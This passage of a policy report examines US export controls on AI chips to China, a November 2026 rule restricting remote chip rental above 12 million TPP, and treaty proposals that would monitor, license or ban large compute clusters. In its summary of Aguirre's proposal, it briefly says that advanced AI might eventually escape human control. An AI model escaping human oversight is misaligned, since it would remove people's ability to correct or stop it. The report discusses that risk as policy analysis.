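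These quantities were large enough for very big clusters. If Tencent's 150,000 chips were all H200s in one data center, their combined dense FP16 speed would be about 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second, which is above the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. At 40% utilization, the cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 20 days.

All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether the department had seriously reviewed the applications. The January rule excludes military users as the export regulations define them, but it does not mention the Pentagon's list. The department responded that the rule imposed significant additional security requirements, and Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

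Few of the approved chips had arrived by summer. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also restricting the trade, approving imports individually and requiring Chinese companies to keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland, according to an August report, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

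Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them. The 879,000 approvals came close to the estimated cap of 900,000, but the rule's ratio is based on chips exported, and deliveries probably never came near the cap.

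## The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

The H200 licenses covered chips shipped to China, but Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centers abroad and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts such rentals in a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. Suppliers need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if they know it will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. The rule also considers a company's ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese.

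BIS issued this as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice. The rule covers data centers "wherever located" and applies based on where their customers are headquartered, although Johnson writes that the affected data centers are in the embargoed countries themselves.

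The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence.") *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will still have to interpret and enforce the rule.

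### How Chinese companies came to rent chips

Export controls already applied to Chinese companies abroad. A seller needed a license to supply restricted chips to a company headquartered in China, even for that company's own data center in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a license and rent them to the Chinese company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot get the chips shipped to them.

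Chinese companies began renting chips early. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the speech-recognition company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia A100s through third parties. Later rentals were much larger. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. If each chip has the B200's score of 36,000 TPP, the total is about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the new threshold.

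### The size of the threshold

Twelve million TPP is a small amount of computing power by the standards of the industry. In H100s it comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

TPP is speed times bit length, so dividing by 16 gives the chips' combined FP16 speed, which is 750,000 TFLOPS, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. The reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order was about 130 times higher. Even the diffusion rule's exception for small orders allowed each customer more than twice as much computing power every year.

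At 40% utilization, a cluster exactly on the new line would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in Biden's order, and about 13 months to perform 10^25, the European Union's threshold. The line is therefore far below the capacity a developer needs to train a leading model in a reasonable time. This is consistent with the rule's stated purpose, which covers running advanced models as well as training them. BIS mentions weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as possible uses, and a developer with a finished model can pursue some of these with a few hundred chips.

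Newer chips use up the threshold faster, as they did the diffusion rule's allocations.

| Chip | Chips at 12 million TPP | Total dense FP16 speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 758 | 0.75 exaFLOPS |
| B200 | 333 | 0.75 exaFLOPS |
| GB300 | 200 | 0.50 exaFLOPS |
| Rubin | 85 | 0.34 exaFLOPS |

An operator can rent one full Vera Rubin rack of 72 chips to Chinese customers without exceeding the threshold, but two racks would exceed it. A Chinese developer that trains in FP16 can rent more than twice as much computing power while staying below the threshold if it uses H100s instead of Rubins.

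The per-device limits still determine which shipments can trigger the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers the chips on the existing control list, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not separately sold high-bandwidth memory. A data center built entirely from chips below those limits, such as Nvidia's H20, would apparently fall outside section 744.24 at any size. The 2022 supercomputer control, by contrast, also covered weaker chips if the supplier knew they were going into a large enough machine.

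### Counting the capacity supplied to a group of customers

Section 744.24 applies to the capacity that a data center supplies to one group of customers, whereas earlier thresholds applied to the capacity that someone owned, bought or installed. A data center with 100,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese companies supplies 7.9 million TPP and is under the threshold, while one with only 1,000 H100s that rents them 800 supplies 12.7 million TPP and is over it.

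A limit on how much Chinese companies may rent fits the concern about China much better than a limit on ownership would. An operator in Finland can build a cluster of any size for European customers without using up an allowance. The US government also doesn't have to assign the operator's country to a tier, as it did under the diffusion rule, to decide how much Chinese companies may rent there.

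However, the operator has to know who its customers are, and it cannot learn this by inspecting the hardware, because the same rack can serve a German university in the morning and a Chinese startup in the afternoon. A takeover could also put an operator over the threshold even if its contracts stayed the same. If a Chinese group bought a Singaporean company that was renting 800 H100s, those chips would start to count on the day of the purchase.

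The wording is unclear on whether Chinese customers count together. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power supplied to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, but later in the same document it refers to "an entity." If all Chinese customers count together, ten unrelated startups renting 200 H100s each would put a data center well over the threshold, at about 32 million TPP. If each customer has its own total, none of them comes close to the threshold. Morrison Foerster uses the plural. Counting customers together is the more natural reading of a rule about "significant volumes of compute" leaving a data center, and it prevents customers from splitting an order among subsidiaries.

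Under either reading, a customer could still split its orders among operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers and have 7,000 in total, or 111 million TPP, while every operator stayed below 12 million. Only the customer would know the total. It might not be able to use all those chips for a single training run, but it could run finished models on them or carry out many small experiments in parallel.

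The threshold also doesn't account for how long the chips are rented, because TPP measures a rate. Renting 800 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold but renting 700 for a year doesn't, even though the second customer can do about 320 times as much computing. A limit on chip-hours would have reflected that difference, but an operator could not have applied it until the hours began to add up. With a limit on capacity, the operator can tell from a proposed contract whether it needs a license.

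### Linked data centers

The rule adds up the capacity supplied from "linked data centers," because an operator could easily stay below a limit on individual buildings by dividing its Chinese customers among several of them. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the definition, data centers are linked if a network, which can consist of digital connections, lets them pool resources, divide work and keep copies of each other's data, so that they operate as one.

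Suppose an operator has one data center in Malaysia and another in Indonesia. It rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies at the first and 400 at the second:

(500 + 400) × 15,832 ≈ 14.2 million TPP.

The two sites supply those customers with 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, so neither exceeds the threshold on its own. If the sites are linked, their combined total exceeds it, and shipping more chips for those customers to either site requires a license. Chips that the sites hold for other customers don't count toward the threshold.

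The 2023 executive order would have counted these sites separately because it defined a cluster as machines in a single data center. BIS's 2024 proposal would have counted them together if they were connected at more than 300 Gbit/s. The new definition depends on what the network is for. Operators therefore can't avoid the rule by installing a slightly slower cable, but they also have no numerical threshold to check their networks against.

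Cloud companies routinely copy data between sites and shift work from busy sites to idle ones for reliability. The links they use may be much too slow to train a large model across sites. A broad reading of the definition could cover most of a cloud company's data centers in a region, or even worldwide. That would make the threshold far stricter for a large company with linked sites than for several small companies that together have the same number of Chinese customers.

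Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might add them together, and to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. In the example, the operator could put its Chinese customers in Malaysia on a network with no connection to the Indonesian site. Whether that would be enough depends on whether BIS looks at the links between whole facilities or only between the machines rented to Chinese companies. If separation works, the operator can keep both groups of customers without a license, but neither group can easily use both sites as one machine. BIS might consider that reasonable, since it wants to keep Chinese companies from assembling large amounts of computing power.

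### What the seller and the operator must know

The supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge," at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to a data center above the threshold. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, and BIS can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that ships 5,000 chips to a newly founded company whose only announced customer is a Chinese AI developer could not safely claim ignorance.

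In 2022, BIS told exporters that they could comply with the supercomputer control by evaluating only the information they received in the ordinary course of business. The new rule instead requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect ownership by companies or individuals in the listed countries. The rule also covers indirect access, including through resellers. If an operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean cloud company that rents them on to a Chinese one, the threshold can still apply.

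The rule also applies to changes in use after the export, because a seller cannot know who the operator's future customers will be. Suppose an operator in Finland buys 5,000 H100s for European customers, and two years later a Chinese carmaker wants to rent 1,000 of them. The original sale did not require a license, but the operator now needs one before it rents out those 1,000 chips, which total 15.8 million TPP. The operator would need the license even if it had bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with the original exporter.

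This provision addresses the old problem of buyers who expand a computer after delivery. The duty now falls on the party that controls the chips. BIS still has to detect operators that ignore it, and an operator outside the United States that doesn't plan to buy more American chips has little reason to volunteer the information.

Operators also cannot rely on the *de minimis* exception, which normally exempts a foreign-made product from American export controls if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Under section 744.24, the rule still covers a foreign-made server that contains a controlled chip if the supplier knows about the prohibited use.

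### Existing rentals and the exemption for recommender systems

Data centers that were already supplying more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. That deadline is four weeks after the comment period ends. Operators must have the license by then, not just apply for it, so meeting the deadline depends on how quickly BIS decides. Separately, qualifying shipments that were already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

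Under the rule, an operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions." This is a strong threat to a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay in business, but a much weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it wants and a long contract with a Chinese customer. BIS cannot take back chips it has already allowed into a country.

BIS reviews applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that still applies to chips for a Chinese company's own data center abroad. Its description of this policy does not distinguish between older and newer chips. For B200s and Rubins, which are too powerful for the January policy on sales to China, renting may therefore be the only legal route with a realistic chance of approval.

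The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that a shopping site or social network shows each user. BIS exempts these systems because, it says, they do not pose the same threat to national security. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the exemption covers only access used entirely for this purpose and comes with reporting requirements.

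The exemption spares many ordinary businesses but could also cover a lot of hardware, because large shopping and video platforms run recommender systems on a huge scale. Requiring exclusive use makes sense because the same chips can train a language model when few people are shopping. But an operator that doesn't look at its customers' code has to rely mainly on their assurances that they run nothing else.

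### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires a license for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or between parties within one of them, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. This requirement has no capacity threshold, so a supplier needs a license to ship even a single server of controlled chips to a Brazilian university, whether or not the university has Chinese users.

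Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files regular reports (monthly, according to Stan). This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, because the American companies can fill a data center in Malaysia without waiting for BIS. They still need a license under section 744.24 if that data center supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

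Under the rule, BIS can review each sale to local companies in the five countries before the chips arrive. In most of the rest of the world, BIS relies on sellers and operators to recognize that a data center will exceed the threshold. Removing the diffusion rule also brought back the older license requirement for countries on several other US control lists, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

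The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. Commerce also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or blacklisting of the companies involved. If operators moved their Chinese customers from Malaysia to a country without a license requirement, Commerce could add that country too. Each addition would bring the rule closer to the worldwide licensing that the administration rejected when it abandoned the diffusion rule.

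### Whether BIS can regulate rentals

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. A customer who rents a chip sends in data and gets back results, but the chip stays with its owner. Wiley Rein concludes that before November 2026, American export controls did not bar data centers from serving customers in countries where the chips themselves could not be sent without a license.

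Section 744.24 does not directly reverse this view, because BIS regulates the shipment of the chip and treats the planned rental as the reason for requiring a license. BIS has used this method before, for example in the 2022 supercomputer control, where the license requirement also depended on where a part was going and what it would be built into. BIS therefore appears to have a fairly strong legal basis for applying the rule to new shipments.

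BIS's case is weaker for chips that operators already own. When an operator in Malaysia signs up a Chinese customer, no hardware moves. BIS can point out that its regulations count a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. An operator could reply that, under the 2009 opinion, the customer receives a service rather than a chip, so the operator is still the end user. Many operators bought their chips while that opinion was BIS's only guidance on the question.

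The law firm Morrison Foerster says that in the rule, BIS also makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS treated some of those arrangements as violations, operators could face penalties for business they had thought was legal. The firm advises companies to review their enforcement risk promptly.

Congress has been working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on January 12, 2026. The bill would give BIS authority over foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or the cloud, to items under its export rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor the Senate version. The bill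 needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law.

Opponents of the November rule could use the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power it is now exercising, because Congress would hardly need to grant an authority that BIS already had. Supporters could answer that the bill clarifies the law and would do things section 744.24 cannot. For example, chips that an American company buys and keeps in a Virginia data center are never exported, so the new section apparently allows the company to rent 10,000 of them to a Chinese company without a license. The bill would let BIS restrict that rental, because BIS would no longer need to tie every restriction to a shipment of hardware.

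### The argument for letting Chinese companies rent

Egan and Heim's case for using cloud companies as gatekeepers is also an argument against driving Chinese customers away from them. If a Chinese company rents chips abroad instead of installing its own in China, the provider can see how much the company uses them and can cut off access if the US government demands it. Chinese developers who rent American chips also have less reason to help Huawei improve its own.

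The strength of this argument depends on who owns the data center. An American cloud company must obey US government orders and has staff who can answer questions. A small operator in Jakarta may know little about what its largest customer is doing and have no duty to tell the US government. Even if a provider cooperates and cuts off a customer, the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

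Licensing could preserve most of the benefit, because BIS can attach conditions to a license, such as regular reports on use. It can also refuse a request for 20,000 Rubins and approve one for 1,000 H100s. But this works only if BIS approves some applications. If it rejects nearly all of them, the large rentals will end or continue in secret, and the United States will lose whatever information it was getting about Chinese companies' work.

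A data center that supplies 11 million TPP to Chinese companies does not need a license and has nothing to report under section 744.24, even if it supplies that much for years. A lower threshold for reporting and a higher one for licenses would have given BIS more information with less interference in ordinary business.

### Reactions in Washington, Beijing and the industry

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could also help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

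China objected the day after BIS released the text. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The second charge is about the rule's reach, since a Malaysian company that rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer may need permission from Washington even though neither party is American. The United States bases its claim to jurisdiction on the technology in the chips, and China rejects that basis.

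China's Commerce Ministry said the measures departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders and promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The warning came days before a planned meeting between Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

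Data center operators worry mainly about the work of compliance. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, warned in August that restrictions on remote use could further burden cloud and data center companies in Southeast Asia. When the House passed its bill in January, Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, told clients to expect closer checks on customers and documentation of individual transactions. A large cloud company would do this by extending systems it already has, but a regional operator with two data centers may have to trace its customers' ownership through several countries for the first time, and keep doing so as the owners change.

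Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise in their comments. BIS could settle the worst uncertainties without changing the threshold by stating whether all Chinese customers are counted together and how closely two data centers must work together before they are treated as linked. Operators with existing Chinese customers have to prepare their license applications before they know whether BIS will clarify these points.

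## Treaty proposals that license or ban large clusters

China disputes the US government's right to decide who may rent a chip in Malaysia. A treaty could settle that dispute by consent. Several researchers have drafted terms for a treaty that would limit clusters everywhere, whoever owns them, but no government has adopted any of these drafts. The drafts go further than export controls because they are meant to stop everyone, including American companies, from building AI systems that the researchers consider too dangerous.

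Three of the proposals set thresholds for computing capacity as well as for training runs. The capacity thresholds range from 16 H100s to about 100,000.

### Monitoring above 16 H100s

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their draft addresses the threat of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe nobody knows how to give such a system aims compatible with human survival, and that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt that could last decades.

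The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. To keep anyone from evading these limits on hidden hardware, it would also require any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. It sets no maximum size for a cluster in such a facility, so 100,000 H100s could keep running existing models under supervision.

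The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to share work. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building exceeds it. The draft also limits the chips' combined memory. It defines an H100-equivalent both as 989 TFLOPS in FP16 and as a TPP of 15,824, which gives different results for newer chips. Two Rubins exceed the limit under the TPP definition, but it takes four under the FP16 definition.

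Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s to fit their training limits. Sixteen H100s working in FP8 at half their peak speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore complete a training run large enough to need approval, but a run large enough to be banned would be impractical. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than hobbyists spend.

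The threshold is below the size that inspectors could reliably find. The draft's commentary rates a site with 100,000 chips as easy to find, one with 10,000 as probably easy, and one with fewer than 100 as possibly quite difficult. In a post explaining the training limits, MIRI concedes that a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable." It argues that a two-year training run would be unprecedentedly long and that someone might notice it.

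Owners would keep their chips but lose much of their control over them. Each government would have to register its covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, listing their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers where available, and interconnects. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Any transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, whereas the diffusion rule let some companies subtract chips they reported as lost.

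Monitors would continuously check what the chips were doing, and the operator would have to switch off any hardware whose use the monitors could not verify. For a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Some small clusters would have to move to larger data centers, where their owners could use them remotely.

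An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring. The technical body's director could change the cluster limit immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The draft provides for sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware.

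### Two proposals with a license and a ban

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, also aims to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. It starts with national laws and institutions meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, then adds international ones. Miotti, who founded and directs the nonprofit ControlAI, describes the plan in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

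*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the plan's thresholds beside those of other proposals. Clusters need a license from 10^17 FLOP/s and are banned above 10^19 FLOP/s. Training runs need a license from 10^25 FLOP and are banned above 10^27 FLOP. At peak speed, a cluster at either capacity threshold would take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the corresponding training threshold. The identical times suggest that the capacity thresholds were chosen to slow down large runs.

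The plan's tools include on-site inspectors, a registry of chip locations, reports on computing use, shutdown switches and identity checks on cloud customers. National regulators would uphold the licensing system. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique based on Chinese case studies, notes that these regulators are meant to be independent of political decision-making.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) addresses a wider set of dangers. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. He expects such systems to concentrate power in a few companies, automate most intellectual work, provoke wars between rival states and eventually escape human control. He argues that many of these risks would remain even if engineers could make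 AI reliably do what people want.

Aguirre uses the same two training limits as *A Narrow Path*, but his rate limits are ten times higher, with licensing from 10^18 FLOP/s and a ban above 10^20. He wants to limit how fast any AI system can run, as well as its training. This differs somewhat from limiting a cluster, because a data center with 200,000 H100s has a capacity of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, but if it runs thousands of separate chatbots, each one uses only a small part of that.

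Under Aguirre's proposal, operators would have to measure and report the computing used to train and run their models. Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. A chip could verify its location, connect only to chips on an approved list, and stop after a set amount of work until an authority renewed its permission. The approved list would limit cluster size directly. Aguirre would start with national rules enforced through the few companies that make specialized AI hardware, and add international agreements later.

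### The lines on one scale

The table converts each rate into a number of H100s, based on their dense FP16 speed. The last column shows how long a cluster exactly at the threshold would take to reach the corresponding training limit if it ran at 40% of that speed.

| Proposal | Capacity line (FLOP/s) | H100s | What crossing it triggers | Matching training limit (FLOP) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
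| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | Registration and monitoring | 10^24 | 5 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 | 101 | License | 10^25 | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | 1,011 | License | 10^25 | 289 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 | 10,100 | Ban | 10^27 | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre | 10^20 | 101,000 | Ban | 10^27 | 289 days |

Scher and colleagues' own estimate of two years is shorter than the table's five because they assume FP8 and 50% utilization.

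Aguirre's ban begins at a cluster capacity about 6,300 times that at which Scher and colleagues require monitoring. A factor of 1,000 comes from the training limits, since Scher and colleagues forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP and Aguirre forbids runs above 10^27. The remaining factor of 6.3 arises because a cluster at Aguirre's threshold could reach its training limit 6.3 times as fast as a cluster at the monitoring threshold could reach its own.

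The gap between the training limits reflects different views on how much AI progress is safe. MIRI wants to keep new models below the 2025 frontier because nobody knows how much computing it takes to create a dangerous one. It compares this to driving toward a cliff in fog, where the right decision is to brake. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would allow much larger runs, but only under license.

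Scher and colleagues can set a low threshold because crossing it leads to monitoring, not a ban. Aguirre's ban begins at 10^20 FLOP/s, the level at which Biden's executive order only required a report. The November 2026 threshold for renting chips to Chinese companies, about 758 H100s, lies between the two licensing thresholds.

The ban in *A Narrow Path* would affect existing clusters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, well above the plan's limit of 10,100. Yet running that cluster for 54 days at 40% utilization would provide about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 3% of the total at which the plan bans a training run. A site with Rubin chips would reach the cluster limit at about six megawatts. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a cap below what countries already have. It made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large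 warships.

### Why limit capacity as well as training

A limit on cluster capacity matters mainly when a developer breaks a ban on large training runs, because it limits how soon the developer could finish one. Arms-control specialists call the time from starting a forbidden program to completing it the breakout time. For a training run, it is at least the total amount of computation the ban forbids divided by the speed the cluster actually achieves.

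Suppose a government withdraws from a treaty and orders a company to carry out a training run of 10^27 FLOP. If the company has a million H100s in one cluster and achieves 40% of their FP16 peak, the run takes

10^27 ÷ (9.89 × 10^20 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. Other governments would barely have time to confirm what was happening. If the treaty had limited the company to a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s, the run would take 289 days. At 10^19 it would take almost eight years, enough for negotiations, sanctions and probably a change of government. This assumes that the company cannot combine several permitted clusters for one run.

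Scher and colleagues' draft sets the lowest threshold, 16 H100s, but does not offer the longest breakout time, because the limit restricts only unmonitored hardware and leaves large monitored sites in place. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's legal maximum, in about seven hours. A run a thousand times larger would take about 290 days.

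Scher and colleagues acknowledge that allowing AI chips to exist may let a violator break out of the agreement too quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they expect strong monitoring and a credible threat of force to be enough, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They also mention stronger safeguards that governments could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

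### The burden on universities and businesses

A limit of 16 H100s would affect many organizations that have no plans to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues count every supercomputer as a covered cluster, so a weather service would be monitored even if it never trained an AI model. A hospital that used more than 10^22 FLOP to train a model on patient records would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to those records.

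Several provisions in the draft are meant to reduce this burden. Anyone could train models below 10^22 FLOP without approval, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. It could also choose less intrusive checks for clusters unlikely to run AI. Staff who reviewed training data would have to log their access and could not take copies. These measures would protect most routine work, but a university with three H100 servers would still have to declare them and might have to move them to another site.

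One reader of MIRI's post, who wanted the proposal to succeed, warned that it might meet resistance because its training limits are far stricter than the thresholds in existing law, which are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. The reader thought legislators had chosen those figures for political feasibility. MIRI agreed and replied that its post had concentrated on safety. That is a reasonable defense of the stricter limits as a safety measure, but governments would still have to persuade their own industries to accept them.

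The licensing thresholds in the other two proposals leave small users more room, but that room shrinks each year as hardware gets faster. One Vera Rubin rack supplies 2.88 × 10^17 FLOP/s in FP16, nearly three times the threshold in *A Narrow Path*, and four racks would exceed Aguirre's. Unless the authorities raised the thresholds, an ordinary company that replaced its old servers might need a license for the first time.

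### Who would control the limits

An authority that can decide who may run a large cluster has considerable power over the economy and political opponents. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* accepts some export controls and customer checks, but argues that chip controls become riskier as they become more severe. Scher and colleagues agree that governments could misuse central AI facilities and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the current path is worse because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give one to ten people unrivaled power. They propose narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

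Their own draft provides little multilateral control. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, including information about other countries' clusters. Those two countries would also be the only initial members of the council, which must agree unanimously before inspectors can search a suspected secret site. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The draft's main remedy is to let each country use its own intelligence services and, in the worst case, act alone.

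*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would spread the authority more widely. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit development above a computing threshold and could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. Broader oversight would make abuse by two governments less likely, though institutes from many countries might take longer to agree on an urgent pause.

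### States that stay outside

A treaty works poorly if AI development moves to countries outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that developers in another country would probably need a couple of years if the United States and China paused together. Their draft would therefore deny by default sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Members could buy chips and use them under supervision, which would give other governments a reason to join.

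This pressure is strong while a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also treats the supply chain as a significant source of leverage, but says the hard questions are whether international restraint is feasible and desirable. The nuclear precedent is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea acquired them after leaving.

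Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse. Enforcement would then depend on whether the other members were willing to use sanctions or force, possibly against a nuclear power.

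A country that joins may also fail to enforce the limits at home. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* uses examples from Chinese technology regulation, finance and energy policy to argue that a regulator that is independent on paper may not be independent in practice. The proposal by Scher and colleagues relies less on domestic regulators, because American and Chinese inspectors would watch each other's clusters directly.

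### Lines that fall as algorithms improve

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI says more recent data point to a faster decline. At the slower rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 after three years to give the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor powerful home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

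The same trend shortens breakout times. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes almost eight years on a cluster of 10^19 FLOP/s. If the computing needed for the same result fell threefold each year, the violator could wait two years and then finish the run in less than a year.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the thresholds, lowering them when tests show that a new model has matched earlier ones with less computation. This would keep the thresholds up to date, but lower limits are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden sites become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100s, which is already roughly the size at which the ban in *A Narrow Path* begins.

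Scher and colleagues would try to stop the decline itself by restricting research on more efficient training methods and AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, and the agreement would protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions would normally be a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the hardware limits useful. Secret research would be harder to detect than a large data center because it might require only a few people with ordinary computers.

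Capacity limits also depend on dangerous systems continuing to need a lot of computing. One reader of MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence, and argued that governments should plan to avoid ever having to enforce a limit that low. A single H100 can do that much computing in a little over a day.

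## Defining a governed facility by its power or its purpose

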